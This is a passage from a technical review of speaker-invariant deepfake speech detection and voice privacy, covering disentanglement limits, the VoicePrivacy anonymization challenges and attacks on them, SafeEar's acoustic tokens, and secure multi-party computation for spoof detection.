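The numbers *m* and *n* are also independent and standard normal, so the collection of recordings looks the same whether it is described by *v* and *a* or by *m* and *n*. In the second description, each number mixes voice and artifacts completely, but the audio alone gives no way to tell that the first description is the right one.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which models had separated the factors well. Models that separated the factors better did not need fewer examples to learn a new task.

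The theorem does not rule out the methods in this section, since a learner can use labels to identify which differences come from the speaker. But labels do not fully determine what to remove, so each method also relies on an assumption. SNAP assumes that identity lies along five straight directions. Gradient reversal assumes that speaker information is gone if one speaker head cannot identify the speaker. The two-branch network assumes that features with no covariance are separate enough. If the assumption is wrong, identity can remain or artifacts can be lost, and a lower detection error does not show which has happened.

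### Why removal can cost accuracy

Labels marking speech as real or synthetic are least helpful for separating signs of synthesis from speaker identity when the speaker's identity predicts the label. Zhao and Gordon's *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) studies a problem with the same structure, in which a classifier must work from features that reveal nothing about a person's demographic group. It proves that if the correct answer is positive more often in one group than in another, a classifier using such features must make errors.

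A simple version of the argument works for voices. Divide the speakers into two groups, and let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the share of each group's clips that are fake. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the detector must flag the same share *q* of clips in each. A group's error rate is then at least the gap between the share of clips flagged and the share that are fake. If 90 of 100 clips are fake and the detector flags 50, for instance, it misses at least 40. Adding the error rates *e*₀ and *e*₁ gives

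*e*₀ + *e*₁ ≥ |*q* − *p*₀| + |*q* − *p*₁| ≥ |*p*₀ − *p*₁|.

If the speaker is completely hidden from a detector, and 10% of one group's clips and 90% of the other's are fake, the detector's error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 80%, an average of 40%. This is true even if the original recordings contain perfectly clear artifacts. Artifacts are much more common in one group, so they reveal something about the speaker, and hiding the speaker completely means hiding some of the artifacts too.

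For Anna and Ben the shares of fakes are 0 and 1, so the average error is at least 50%, no better than guessing. If every speaker has the same share of fakes, the bound is zero and removing speaker information need not increase the error. But then knowing the speaker doesn't help predict the label, so there is no shortcut to remove. Complete removal therefore raises the minimum error most on datasets where the speaker's identity best predicts the label.

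ASVspoof 5 may be one of them, because most of the voice clusters that Dao and colleagues found in its training set contained only fakes. Both of their methods for removing identity did worse on its evaluation set than an ordinary detector, as expected from the bound. The bound can't be the whole explanation, since reinforcing identity also made detection worse. Gradient reversal also probably leaves some identity information, which weakens the bound.

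The bound applies only to data in which voices and labels are linked in this way. A detector could lose accuracy on such data but gain it on other corpora, where the link is absent and relying on it would cause errors. Dao and colleagues hope for this trade-off, and their results on other corpora are consistent with it.

A developer could avoid this tradeoff by hiding the speaker separately among real clips and among fake ones, instead of across all clips together. The detector could then flag a different share of each speaker's clips, and the bound would no longer apply. Zhao and Gordon suggest that future work could instead weight the training examples so that each voice's real and fake clips count equally in total. For a voice with 10 real clips and 90 fake ones, each real clip would count nine times as much as a fake one.

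The methods described here do neither, but both would be easy to add to SInMT or the teacher method. Neither would help with Anna and Ben, because no weighting can balance a voice that has clips in only one class. To fix that, the dataset's builders would have to clone Anna's voice and record Ben speaking.

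## How can one tell whether a speaker's identity has been removed?

A low detection error does not show whether a detector's features still contain the speaker's identity. Any remaining identity information matters most if the features leave the bank. A detector avoids a speaker shortcut if it decides without using identity, but protecting the caller's privacy also requires that nobody at the detection company can recover the identity from the features. Gradient reversal trains a network to defeat one speaker classifier, but an attacker who obtains the features can train a new one on them.

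### Training a new classifier on the features

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that information can survive an attempt to remove it. They trained a network to judge the sentiment of Twitter messages and used gradient reversal to hide whether the author wrote African-American or Standard American English, which they treated as a proxy for race. The opposing classifier, trained alongside the network to detect the dialect, ended up at 49.0% accuracy, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same messages. It scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on messages that had played no part in the training. Without gradient reversal, a new classifier scored 64.5%, so the reversal had removed only some of the information.

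The new classifier had no advantage in design or data, so it probably succeeded because the network had stopped changing. During training, the network can encode the information in a new way each time the opposing classifier learns to read it, but an attacker works on finished features and can take as long as necessary. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger opposing classifiers, stronger reversal and several opposing classifiers at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

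Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, studied a speech recogniser whose first part, the encoder, could run on a user's phone and send its output to a server. They trained the encoder using gradient reversal against a classifier trained to recognise 251 speakers. They then froze the encoder, trained the classifier further, and measured how often it identified the right speaker. They also trained a separate speaker-verification network on the encoder's output and tested it on speakers it had not encountered before.

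| What the attacker receives | Speaker named correctly, of 251 | Verification EER, new speakers | Words the recogniser got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spectral features | 93.1% | 5.7% | – |
| Encoder output, no reversal | 46.3% | 23.1% | 10.9% |
| Encoder output, weak reversal | 6.4% | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Encoder output, strong reversal | 2.5% | 19.6% | 12.5% |

Strong reversal hid the speakers almost completely from the classifier, but the verification network recognised new speakers slightly better than before, with its EER falling from 23.1% to 19.6%. A developer who checked only the classifier would have wrongly concluded that the reversal had greatly improved privacy.

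Srivastava and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that few speakers were used for the reversal and that the classifier was not trained to compare two voices. The verification network was also trained on much more speech, about 1,400 hours counting artificially degraded copies, compared with 97 hours for the classifier.

Most of the protection came from ordinary speech recognition training, which raised the EER from 5.7% to 23.1% without any attempt to hide the speaker. Training a network to detect spoofed speech may have a similar effect, since small classifiers could identify speakers only poorly from AASIST's embeddings in the probing study. But a stronger attacker might have done better.

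SNAP's near-zero silhouette score for speakers and the two-branch network's low average cosine cannot replace an attack as a test of whether these speaker-invariant detectors have removed speaker identity. Srivastava and colleagues measured a silhouette score of −0.09 for their verification network's embeddings of ten speakers after strong reversal, but the network could still tell new speakers apart with an equal error rate (EER) of 19.6%.

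A better test would be to freeze the detector, compute its features for genuine recordings of a thousand or more people, and train a speaker verification network on those features. An attacker would then use the network to try to match recordings of new people. Running the same attack on an ordinary detector would show how much the speaker removal had helped to hide identity. The recordings should all be genuine, because the network might match cloned recordings by their generator instead of their speaker.

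### An audit of general audio embeddings

Features can reveal the speaker even if they come from a network that was not built for speech. Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, audited four networks that developers use to recognise sounds such as alarms, coughs and breaking glass. A smart speaker might send these networks' embeddings to a server instead of the audio, on the assumption that embeddings are safer.

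The audit used 100 two-second clips of three men and two women from Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection of speech. For each speaker, the attacker had one enrolment clip and trained a logistic regression to identify the speaker in five other clips. Chhaglani repeated this ten times with different random choices. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally.

| Network | Speaker identified (chance 20%) | Gender identified (chance 50%) |
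|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 72% | 100% |
| PANNs | 52% | 83% |
| AST | 51% | 88% |
| YAMNet | 43% | 73% |

Chhaglani also compared the embeddings with those of ECAPA-TDNN, the speaker-recognition network, without training an attacker. This comparison used canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of numbers in two sets of embeddings that rise and fall together. CLAP was again the most revealing and YAMNet the least.

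The test had only five speakers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well an attacker could find one person among thousands. Contributors to Common Voice record themselves, so the attacker may also have recognised a microphone or a room. The gender test had the same people in its training and test clips, so it could have succeeded by recognising individuals. Still, one of the simplest classifiers beat chance with all four networks, using one two-second sample per person. None of the networks is a spoofing detector, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a detector's embeddings are private just because they are not audio.

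### How the VoicePrivacy challenges test a disguise

Researchers have tested voice anonymization, which produces disguised audio instead of features, on a much larger scale. The VoicePrivacy challenges have run since 2020, and the result depends on what the organisers assume about the attacker:

- **Ignorant:** the attacker does not know about the disguise and compares the disguised recording with ordinary recordings of a known person, using an ordinary verification network.
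- **Lazy-informed:** the attacker knows the software and disguises the known person's recordings too, but still uses an ordinary verification network.
- **Semi-informed:** the attacker also retrains the verification network on disguised speech. The attacker knows the software but not the random choices it made for a particular recording.

The 2020 edition used all three. Later editions used the semi-informed attacker for their rankings, since retraining can make an attacker much stronger.

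Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe the 2024 test, which used English audiobooks from LibriSpeech and went as follows:

1. The anonymizer disguised 1,496 test recordings by 40 people, choosing the new voice for each recording separately.
2. The attacker took 438 recordings of 29 known people and disguised them with the same software.
3. The attacker disguised another 104,014 recordings by 921 other people, and trained an ECAPA-TDNN network to recognise the original speakers behind them.
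4. The attacker compared the embedding of each test recording with each known person's average embedding.
5. The organisers calculated the EER from 997 pairs with the same speaker and 20,653 pairs with different speakers of the same gender. They did this separately for men and women and averaged the two.

An anonymiser could score well by outputting noise, so the organisers also measured how many words a speech recogniser got wrong and how often a classifier picked the right emotion out of four.

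Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems. The attacker had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.6% on undisguised speech. Six systems raised it to at least 40%, although two of these did not fully follow the rules. T8-1 achieved the highest EER, 49.5%, which is almost the same as guessing. It transcribed each recording with the speech recogniser Whisper, then converted the transcript back to speech. This kept the words fairly well, with 3.75% wrong compared with 1.85% in the original recordings, but destroyed most of the emotion. The emotion classifier's average accuracy fell from 71% to 30.6%, where guessing gives 25%.

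The same team's T8-5 applied this method to randomly chosen recordings and voice conversion to the rest. It had an EER of 41.3% and an emotion accuracy of 47%. Another team's T10-2 kept emotion accuracy at 60.8% with an EER of 40.4%, but its developers had not disguised the attacker's training data in the same way as the test recordings. Such a mismatch can weaken the attacker and make the anonymizer look better than it is.

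### Stronger attackers

After the 2024 test, in which developers' anonymizers faced a fixed attacker, the next competition had teams build the attackers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) used three reference anonymizers and four of the top entries from 2024 as targets, and drew 55 submissions from 11 teams. The best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points compared with the original attacker, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%.

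*VoxATtack* (Aloradi, Gaznepoglu and colleagues, 2025) later introduced another attacker that analyses both the disguised voice and a transcript. The paper also reports results for the earlier attackers. The table gives EERs in per cent on the test set.

| Anonymizer | Method | 2024 attacker | Best challenge attacker | VoxATtack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | Phonetic transcript, artificial voice, altered pitch | 27.3 | 20.5 | 19.9 |
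| B4 | Neural codec and language model | 30.3 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| B5 | Simplified speech-recogniser features, original pitch | 34.3 | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| T8-5 | Random choice between transcription and voice conversion | 41.3 | 24.9 | 24.5 |
| T10-2 | Neural codec with separate identity and emotion | 40.6 | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| T12-5 | B5 with smoothed pitch | 42.8 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| T25-1 | B5's word features with another speaker's style | 42.1 | 27.7 | 30.3 |

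Against better attackers, the EERs of the four top entries fell from close to the ideal of 50% to between 22.6% and 27.7%. The entries still offer some protection, since the attacker's EER on undisguised speech is about 5%, but they lost much of their apparent lead over the reference systems. T12-5 had seemed 8.5 points better than B5, the system it modifies, but the best challenge attacker had an EER of 25.5% on both. Smoothing the pitch had apparently made the 2024 attacker less accurate without hiding much from a better one.

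Most of the winning attacks used familiar methods. The team with the best attack on six of the seven anonymizers took a speaker-verification network that already worked well on ordinary speech and adapted it to anonymized recordings. Aloradi and colleagues achieved a similar improvement with the same type of network as the 2024 attacker. Without using the transcript, their version lowered the EER on T12-5 from 42.8% to 26.8%. They attribute such gains to training settings, but their network had also been trained beforehand on another large collection of speech, and they adjusted its scores for each comparison. Whichever of these changes helped most, the high EERs of 2024 were partly due to an attacker that had not been trained well.

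Another experiment by Aloradi and colleagues suggests that T10-2 benefited from the mismatch in its training data. When they trained VoxATtack on speech from all seven anonymizers, its average EER on T10-2's development and test sets fell from 29.0% to 21.4%, which moved T10-2 from one of the hardest systems to attack to one of the two easiest.

### Recognising readers by their words

VoxATtack also shows a problem with the test recordings. Using only the transcripts, it had an average EER of 35.8%, which was better than the 2024 attacker managed with the disguised speech from any of the four top entries.

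Passages from the same audiobook share names and vocabulary, so an attacker can match a reader's recordings by topic. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) describes tests in which software transcribed each recording and a text-to-speech system read the transcript aloud, as T8-1 does. The transcript does not preserve the original voice, pitch or timing, but an attacker could still recognise speakers in LibriSpeech, which leaves the words as the explanation.

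The EER can therefore mislead. A weak attacker makes a voice disguise look better than it is, while an attacker that uses the words can make even a perfect one look flawed. T8-1 preserves nearly all the words, so its EER would probably fall from 49.5% to around 36% against the transcript-only attacker. This drop would not mean the voice disguise had failed. Words can still identify speakers, though, and probably give away even more when people talk about their own lives than when they read novels aloud.

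### The 2026 challenge

The organisers of the VoicePrivacy Challenge adopted a stronger attacker for the 2026 edition. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, describes a model that combines WavLM with ECAPA-TDNN and is first trained to recognise the original speakers in about 9,000 hours of voice-converted speech. Developers then train it further on the output of their own anonymizer.

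The plan reports an EER of 16.9% for B3, 14.3% for B4 and 21.3% for B5, all lower than the best results in the table above. The comparison is not exact, because about half of the different-speaker pairs in the 2026 test now pair a man with a woman. An attacker can easily reject such a pair if the disguise leaves traces of the speaker's gender. B2, the reference system that only shifts resonances, had an EER of 4.7%, against 3.9% for undisguised speech, so it offers almost no protection against this attacker.

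A new multilingual track gives some idea of what the attacker uses. Two of its reference anonymizers, BM2 and BM3, rebuild speech from a transcript with an artificial voice. BM2 keeps the original timing and alters the original pitch and energy, while BM3 predicts all three from the text.

| EER, per cent | French | Spanish | German | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised speech | 7.5 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
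| BM2, based on the original rhythm and melody | 16.6 | 10.0 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| BM3, with rhythm and melody predicted from text | 46.5 | 45.7 | 47.3 | 22.7 |

Rhythm and melody evidently reveal a lot about the speaker, even when the voice itself is artificial. Discarding them brought the attacker's performance close to chance in three languages, but not in English. Miao and colleagues do not explain the exception. Differences in wording could be a factor, although the recordings in the other languages are audiobooks too. The attacker was earlier trained on English speech, which may have made it better at exploiting any speaker information that BM3 leaves in.

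### Why an average can hide exposed speakers

Even with a strong attacker, the EER summarizes a whole set of comparisons and may be accurate for few of the people in it. In the 2024 results, the anonymizer T17 had an average EER of 27%, but the EER was 34% for women and 20% for men.

Differences between individuals can be much larger. Suppose an anonymizer fails completely for one speaker in ten, so that the attacker's score for a true match is always higher than any score for a false one. For everyone else, true and false matches have the same distribution of scores. If the attacker's threshold accepts a share *f* of false matches, it rejects none of the exposed speakers' true matches and a share 1 − *f* of everyone else's. Overall, it rejects 0.9(1 − *f*) of the true matches. The two error rates are equal when

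*f* = 0.9(1 − *f*), so *f* = 0.9/1.9 ≈ 47.4%.

An EER of 47.4% looks almost perfect, yet a tenth of the speakers have no protection at all.

The attacker does not have to use the threshold at which the two error rates are equal. In this example, a high threshold would identify every exposed speaker with no false matches. *VoxGuard* therefore argues for measuring privacy at low false-positive rates, where even a few successful identifications are a serious breach. Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* that for an attacker with well-calibrated scores, the EER is an upper limit on the total error rate, so it tends to overstate the protection.

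*A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) compared individual speakers across several anonymizers and attackers and found that few were consistently easy or hard to recognise. Each person's risk depended strongly on the combination of anonymizer and attacker. A developer who wants to protect the most vulnerable speakers would therefore have to identify them again for every new anonymizer and every stronger attack.

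### Measuring disclosure in bits

Similarity rank disclosure, the measure that Chandra and colleagues tested, replaces the yes-or-no decision with a ranking. The attacker compares a disguised recording with reference recordings of *N* people, one of whom is the speaker, and sorts them from most to least similar. Repeating this for many recordings gives the probability γⱼ that the true speaker comes in place *j*. If the recordings reveal nothing, every place has a probability of 1/*N*. The disclosure at place *j* is

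log₂(*N*γⱼ) bits.

A disclosure of one bit means the true speaker is twice as likely to be in that place in the attacker's ranking as with random guessing, and two bits mean four times as likely. With 40 people, the maximum is log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, reached when the attacker always ranks the right person first.

In the example with one exposed speaker in ten, the correct person ranks first for every recording of an exposed speaker and for one in 40 of the other recordings. The probability of ranking first is therefore 0.1 + 0.9/40 = 0.1225, which gives a maximum disclosure of log₂(40 × 0.1225), or about 2.3 bits. The average over all recordings is about 0.15 bits. Reporting only this average or the EER of 47.4% would hide the problem that the maximum shows.

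Chandra and colleagues applied the measure to the seven anonymizers from the Attacker Challenge, using 40 LibriSpeech speakers. With embeddings from an ordinary speaker-recognition network, the distribution of ranks was nearly flat for B5, T12-5 and T25-1, a sign of good protection. The true speaker clearly tended to rank near the top with T10-2 and, to a lesser extent, with T8-5. T10-2 had ranked ahead of B5 by 2024 EER, but the Attacker Challenge reversed their order, which agrees with the distributions of ranks.

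For every anonymizer except T25-1, embeddings from a network trained to recognise speakers by cues such as rhythm, accent and speaking style put the right person first more often than ordinary embeddings did. Most anonymizers change the sound of the voice more than the way a person talks, which fits the difference between BM2 and BM3. Pitch alone, or the way people pronounced individual sounds, was usually not enough to identify anyone after anonymization.

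A rank does not record how convincing a match is, so the measure treats a correct match that comes first by a wide margin the same as one that barely comes first. It also combines all speakers into one distribution, so its maximum corresponds to a position in the ranking rather than a particular person. *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure* (Šterns et al., 2026) addresses these problems with a measure that converts the similarity scores for each recording into the probability that a well-calibrated attacker would assign to each candidate. The measure then expresses the loss of privacy for that recording in bits.

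In tests of leading systems from the 2024 challenge, some with an EER of about 48% still disclosed up to one bit of information about the speaker in the worst case. One bit doubles an attacker's chance of guessing correctly, from 0.1% to 0.2% among 1,000 candidates, which hardly matters by itself. But a phone call contains many sentences by the same person, and if each of ten sentences independently doubled the odds, the chance would rise to about 50%. Real sentences would reveal less, since one bit is the worst case and sentences in the same voice partly repeat the same information.

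An attacker can also gain one bit by learning the speaker's gender, if half of the candidates are men. The 2024 EER could not reflect this leak, because it compared men only with men and women only with women. In *Beyond EER*, Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2026) tested five other anonymizers and found that an anonymizer can leak gender almost completely. One of the five, SHADOW, had an EER of 45.4% when attackers compared its output with original recordings. But when a classifier scored SHADOW's output for a random man and a random woman, the scores correctly showed which was which 95.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% for undisguised speech.

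SHADOW's EER may also overstate how well it hides identity, because the verification systems in this test had not been trained on its output. Seo and colleagues found that its disguised embeddings still had a strong linear relationship with the originals, which an attacker might exploit by retraining a verification system. PHORTRESS was the only one of the five systems that brought both the EER and the gender classifier's accuracy close to chance and also broke this relationship. However, it garbled the speech so badly that speech recognisers made about 70 errors for every 100 words.

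## Can a service check a recording without learning its words or its speaker?

A detection company only has to return a score, so what the bank sends it doesn't have to be speech that people can use, as a voice anonymizer's output does. The bank could remove the words from the recording first, or encrypt the recording in a way that still allows computation. It could also run the detector itself and send nothing.

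### SafeEar: sending the sound without the words

*SafeEar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for cases where the company checking the speech detects fakes reliably but might also eavesdrop. Software on the user's phone splits the speech into semantic tokens, which carry the words, and acoustic tokens, which carry voice quality, rhythm and melody. The phone sends only the acoustic tokens to the company. Li and colleagues reason that a cloner imitates how a person sounds, so the evidence of forgery should be in the sound, not the words.

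A neural codec based on Encodec splits the speech. Its encoder turns every 20 milliseconds of audio into a vector, which eight quantizers approximate in sequence. Each quantizer picks the closest entry in its codebook, subtracts it, and passes the remainder to the next one. During training, a decoder rebuilds the audio from all eight choices, which forces the encoder to keep fine detail.

To make the first quantizer carry the words, Li and colleagues trained it to imitate HuBERT, a self-supervised model whose features mostly reflect what someone is saying. For frame *t*, let *S*ₜ be the first quantizer's output, *H*ₜ the average of HuBERT's features over its layers, and *W* a learned matrix that makes the two comparable. Training raises the value of

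(1/*T*) Σₜ log σ(cos(*W* *S*ₜ, *H*ₜ)),

where *T* is the number of frames and σ is the logistic function. The seven other quantizers describe what is left, and their choices are the acoustic tokens.

Subtracting the words in this way may not remove them completely. Suppose the encoder gives one speech sound the value 12 and another the value 19, and the first codebook contains only 10 and 20. The remainders are 2 and −1, so the two sounds can still be told apart. The first quantizer also misses some of the content. A speech recognizer trained on the semantic tokens got 6.68% of words wrong, compared with 2.55% for one trained on the full waveform, and some of the missing information may have ended up in the acoustic tokens.

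SafeEar therefore adds two more steps on the phone. A bottleneck layer compresses the seven streams of acoustic tokens to the size of one. A shuffle layer then rearranges the 50 frames within each second, so the sounds of a word no longer come in order. Li and colleagues calculate that four seconds of speech have (50!)⁴ possible orders, or about 10²⁵⁸, far too many for an attacker to try.

That calculation does not apply to the tested version of SafeEar. By default, SafeEar reverses the frames within each second, and anyone who knows this can restore their order. Protection against such an attacker has to come from the bottleneck and the subtraction.

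At the company, a small two-layer transformer classifies four seconds of tokens as bona fide or spoofed. To prepare it for phone calls and social media, Li and colleagues passed training recordings through six codecs: Opus, G.722, GSM, μ-law, A-law and MP3. The later journal version, *Critical Information Only*, adds simulated room echo and a fifth benchmark dataset.

### What SafeEar costs in accuracy

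Li and colleagues tested SafeEar on two ASVspoof editions and on CVoiceFake, a dataset they built. CVoiceFake contains about 1.25 million real and fake clips in English, Chinese, German, French and Italian, based on Common Voice recordings. The fakes come from three neural vocoders (Parallel WaveGAN, Multi-band MelGAN and Style MelGAN) and two older signal-processing methods (Griffin-Lim and WORLD). All clips went through MP3 compression. Since these five methods only turn acoustic features into waveforms, most of the fakes are probably rebuilt recordings of real speakers rather than clones saying new sentences.

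The table gives EERs in per cent. The last row shows how much higher SafeEar's EER was than that of the best detector with access to the full recording.

| Detector | What it receives | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021 | CVoiceFake, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawformer | Full recording | 1.05 | 8.72 | 1.28 |
| AASIST | Full recording | 1.20 | 9.15 | 1.89 |
| Wav2Vec2 with SafeEar's classifier | Full recording | 3.82 | 6.64 | 11.57 |
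| RawNet2 | Full recording | 5.64 | 9.50 | – |
| SafeEar | Acoustic tokens | 3.10 | 7.22 | 2.02 |
| Price of privacy, in points | | 2.05 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The small gap on ASVspoof 2021 makes SafeEar look better than it should, because its training included telephone codecs, while the figures for the other detectors are their official results. When Li and colleagues gave every detector the same codec training, Rawformer's EER was 1.7 to 4.3 points lower than SafeEar's in each of the seven transmission conditions in the 2021 data. On calls compressed with GSM, for example, Rawformer had an EER of 3.91% and SafeEar 8.19%.

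The gap is wider with newer detectors. Several built on XLS-R have EERs of about 1% on the same 2021 telephone data, according to results collected in *A Federated Deepfake Speech Detection Method Based on Layer-Wise Center-Guided Weighting Aggregation* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A bank that chose the published version of SafeEar over one of these would accept an error rate about six percentage points higher.

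None of these comparisons isolates the effect of removing the words, because the detectors also differ in design. A cleaner test would train SafeEar's own classifier on all eight token streams in their original order. Li and colleagues came closest to this test when they fed acoustic tokens to older classifiers that normally use spectral features. On ASVspoof 2019, one classifier's EER rose from 4.80% to 6.09%, and another's rose from 5.06% to 10.41%.

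Li and colleagues trained on six ASVspoof 2019 attacks and tested on 13 others, so that result covers unseen generators, but those attacks date from 2019 or earlier. For CVoiceFake, they randomly assigned 80% of the clips in each language to training and 20% to testing. All five generation methods therefore occur in both parts, so the test includes no unseen generators, and the same speakers may occur in both parts too. It is therefore unknown how well acoustic tokens reveal the output of a recent voice-cloning system.

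A version trained only on English had an EER of 5.05% on English, but 13.25% on Italian and 15.92% on French, even though the fakes came from the same five methods. Training on Chinese alone worked better, with an average EER of 5.19% over the five languages. The codec was trained on English audiobooks in every case, so the large differences must come from the classifier's training data.

### Could the company recover the words?

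Li and colleagues measured the protection by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if a recognizer adds many words. They considered three kinds of attacker:

- **Naive:** the attacker runs 960 hours of transcribed speech through SafeEar and trains a speech recognizer on the resulting tokens.
- **Knowledgeable:** the attacker turns the tokens back into audio with SafeEar's decoder, then uses existing recognizers or listens to the result.
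- **Adaptive:** the attacker also restores the original order of the frames before decoding them.

In the listening tests, 68 people who spoke English and Chinese wrote down what they heard. The table gives English word error rates in per cent. The recognizer figures are from one LibriSpeech test set.

| Attack | On the original recording | On SafeEar's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, newly trained Conformer recognizer | 2.55 | 106.2 |
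| Knowledgeable, five existing recognizers | 3.15–8.09 | 98.59–101.1 |
| Knowledgeable, human listeners | 24.45 | 98.31 |
| Adaptive, human listeners | 24.45 | 96.37 |

The lowest word error rate of any recognizer trained on the tokens was 93.93%, on another part of LibriSpeech. Results were similar in the other four languages, with a minimum of 90.89% for Chinese. Listeners rated the clarity of the original speech at 9.38 out of 10, the decoded tokens at 1.10, and the decoded tokens in the right order at 1.60. Someone at the detection company who simply played back the data would understand almost nothing.

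But the most obvious strong attack is missing. The naive attacker trains a new recognizer but leaves the frames in reverse order. The adaptive attacker corrects the order but relies on a decoder and recognizers not trained for speech without its first token stream. An attacker could do both by restoring the frame order within each second and training a recognizer on the corrected tokens. Work on speaker privacy has repeatedly found that an attacker who retrains on protected data recovers much more, and the same could be true here. The naive attacker may fail largely because of the reversal, which is trivial to undo.

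The average word error rate is also a poor measure of how easily the most sensitive words can be recognized. Account numbers use only ten different digits, so spotting digits is much easier than transcribing an audiobook. A company that processes thousands of calls to one bank could train a recognizer for digits and the bank's usual phrases.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot offer a strong mathematical guarantee. They have also released their code, which downloads a ready-made codec called SpeechTokenizer, so an attacker would not have to build the tools from scratch.

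### The voice remains

SafeEar hides what the caller says but does not try to hide who is calling. The acoustic tokens are supposed to contain the quality of the voice, because Li and colleagues expect the detector to find its evidence there. Reversing the frames does not hide the speaker, since the frames are unchanged and the original rhythm is easy to restore. A detection company could probably train a speaker-verification network on the tokens and match callers across calls or against recordings of known people, though Li and colleagues did not test this attack.

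SafeEar's acoustic tokens might even help someone clone the caller's voice. Generators such as VALL-E imitate a voice from the codec tokens of a short sample, and SafeEar's tokens are closely related to these. A generator that already had suitable words could perhaps copy the voice from those tokens.

The vendor study *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* gives indirect evidence on whether the phone could also remove the voice's timbre. It tested a commercial detector on 10,240 samples, including the output of eight voice-cloning systems, and found that accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between harmless and malicious content, and likewise by gender, age and region of the United States. This supports SafeEar's premise that a detector can do without the words. It is weaker evidence about timbre, because a detector may need information about the type of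 voice to judge all voices equally well.

The detectors trained to suppress speaker identity offer somewhat better evidence, though their features may still reveal the speaker. A direct test would add a speaker-removal step to SafeEar's software on the phone, then train a speaker-verification network on what the phone sends. If that network couldn't recognize the speaker but the detector still worked, the service could check a recording without learning its words or its speaker. No published experiment appears to have done this.

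### Who sees what when the computation is hidden

Another approach keeps all the information in the recording but prevents the company from reading it. The table compares the main designs, assuming everyone follows the rules.

| Design | What the company or its servers receive | Who learns the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SafeEar | Acoustic tokens, which contain the voice | The company and the bank |
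| Secure multi-party computation | Shares of the recording that look random, one on each server | The bank |
| Homomorphic encryption | An encrypted recording | The bank |
| Detection on the bank's computer or user's device | Nothing | The bank or user |
| Federated training | Changes to a detector, computed from training recordings | Depends on where the finished detector runs |

The verdict is sensitive too. A company that knows its own verdicts learns which calls a bank doubted and how often fraudsters target the bank. If the bank attaches a customer number, the company also learns whose account was involved.

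A verdict also reveals something about the detector, so a fraudster who can submit recordings repeatedly can adjust a clone until the detector accepts it. A company that receives readable audio might notice a long series of nearly identical clips, but one that receives only encrypted data would have to limit the number of requests instead.

### Splitting the recording between two servers

Chouchane, Brossier and colleagues (2021) built PRIVASP, which they describe in *Privacy-preserving voice anti-spoofing using secure multi-party computation* as the first spoofing detector to protect privacy. PRIVASP splits each number describing the recording into two shares and sends one share to each of two servers.

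Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 100, and one of the numbers is 37. The bank picks a random share, say 81, for one server and sends 56 to the other. Neither share reveals anything by itself, but 81 + 56 = 137, which wraps around to 37. If the detector has to multiply this number by 3, each server multiplies its own share, giving 43 and 68 after wrapping. Their sum wraps around to 11, and so does 3 × 37 = 111. A real system wraps around at a number large enough not to affect the results.

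Chouchane and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, both servers can read the detector's parameters, so each can multiply its shares by them as in the example. In the second, the company that owns the detector splits the parameters as well. This version is slower because multiplying two hidden numbers requires extra random values and messages between the servers. Both versions fail if the two servers pool their shares, so the bank would want independent organizations to run the servers.

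The detector is a tiny network with one hidden layer of 512 or 1,024 units. Its input is 2,970 numbers, made up of 30 spectral coefficients for each of 99 overlapping frames in the first 1.5 seconds of a recording. A larger network would need many more of the operations that are slow on shares, such as deciding whether a secret-shared number is negative. The table gives results for 1,024 units on ASVspoof 2019.

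| PRIVASP version | EER | Time per recording |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.03% | 2.8 ms |
| Recording hidden from the servers | 7.02% | 95.8 ms |
| Recording and detector hidden from the servers | 7.02% | 349.6 ms |

The secret sharing did not reduce accuracy. It made the detector 34 or 125 times slower, but still fast enough for a phone call. Chouchane and colleagues mention only one PC in their set-up, so their timings probably leave out the delay of sending messages between distant servers.

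PRIVASP loses accuracy mainly because its network is so small. Other detectors in the same comparison had EERs as low as 3.50%, and AASIST later reached 1.20% on this dataset. PRIVASP made no errors on the development set, which has the same attacks as the training set, so nearly all its difficulty was with generators it had not seen in training. It may also have used the opening silence as a shortcut, since it examines only the start of each clip.

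Larger networks take much more time and data transfer to run this way. CMU Portugal (2022), a research partnership, published figures from Francisco Teixeira's project on computing speaker embeddings securely. The project used an x-vector model, which typically has a few million parameters. Processing one input took 10.9 seconds and 133 megabytes of traffic between three servers. A four-server version that also withstands a server that breaks the protocol's rules took 18.0 seconds and 360 megabytes.

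Processing many inputs together was much more efficient. With 256 at once, the three-server version needed about 0.29 seconds and 6.6 megabytes for each. A bank could check yesterday's calls this way overnight, but a clerk with a caller on the line has only one recording to check. Current detectors based on XLS-R have 300 million parameters or more, so each check would need far more time and data.

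### Computing on an encrypted recording

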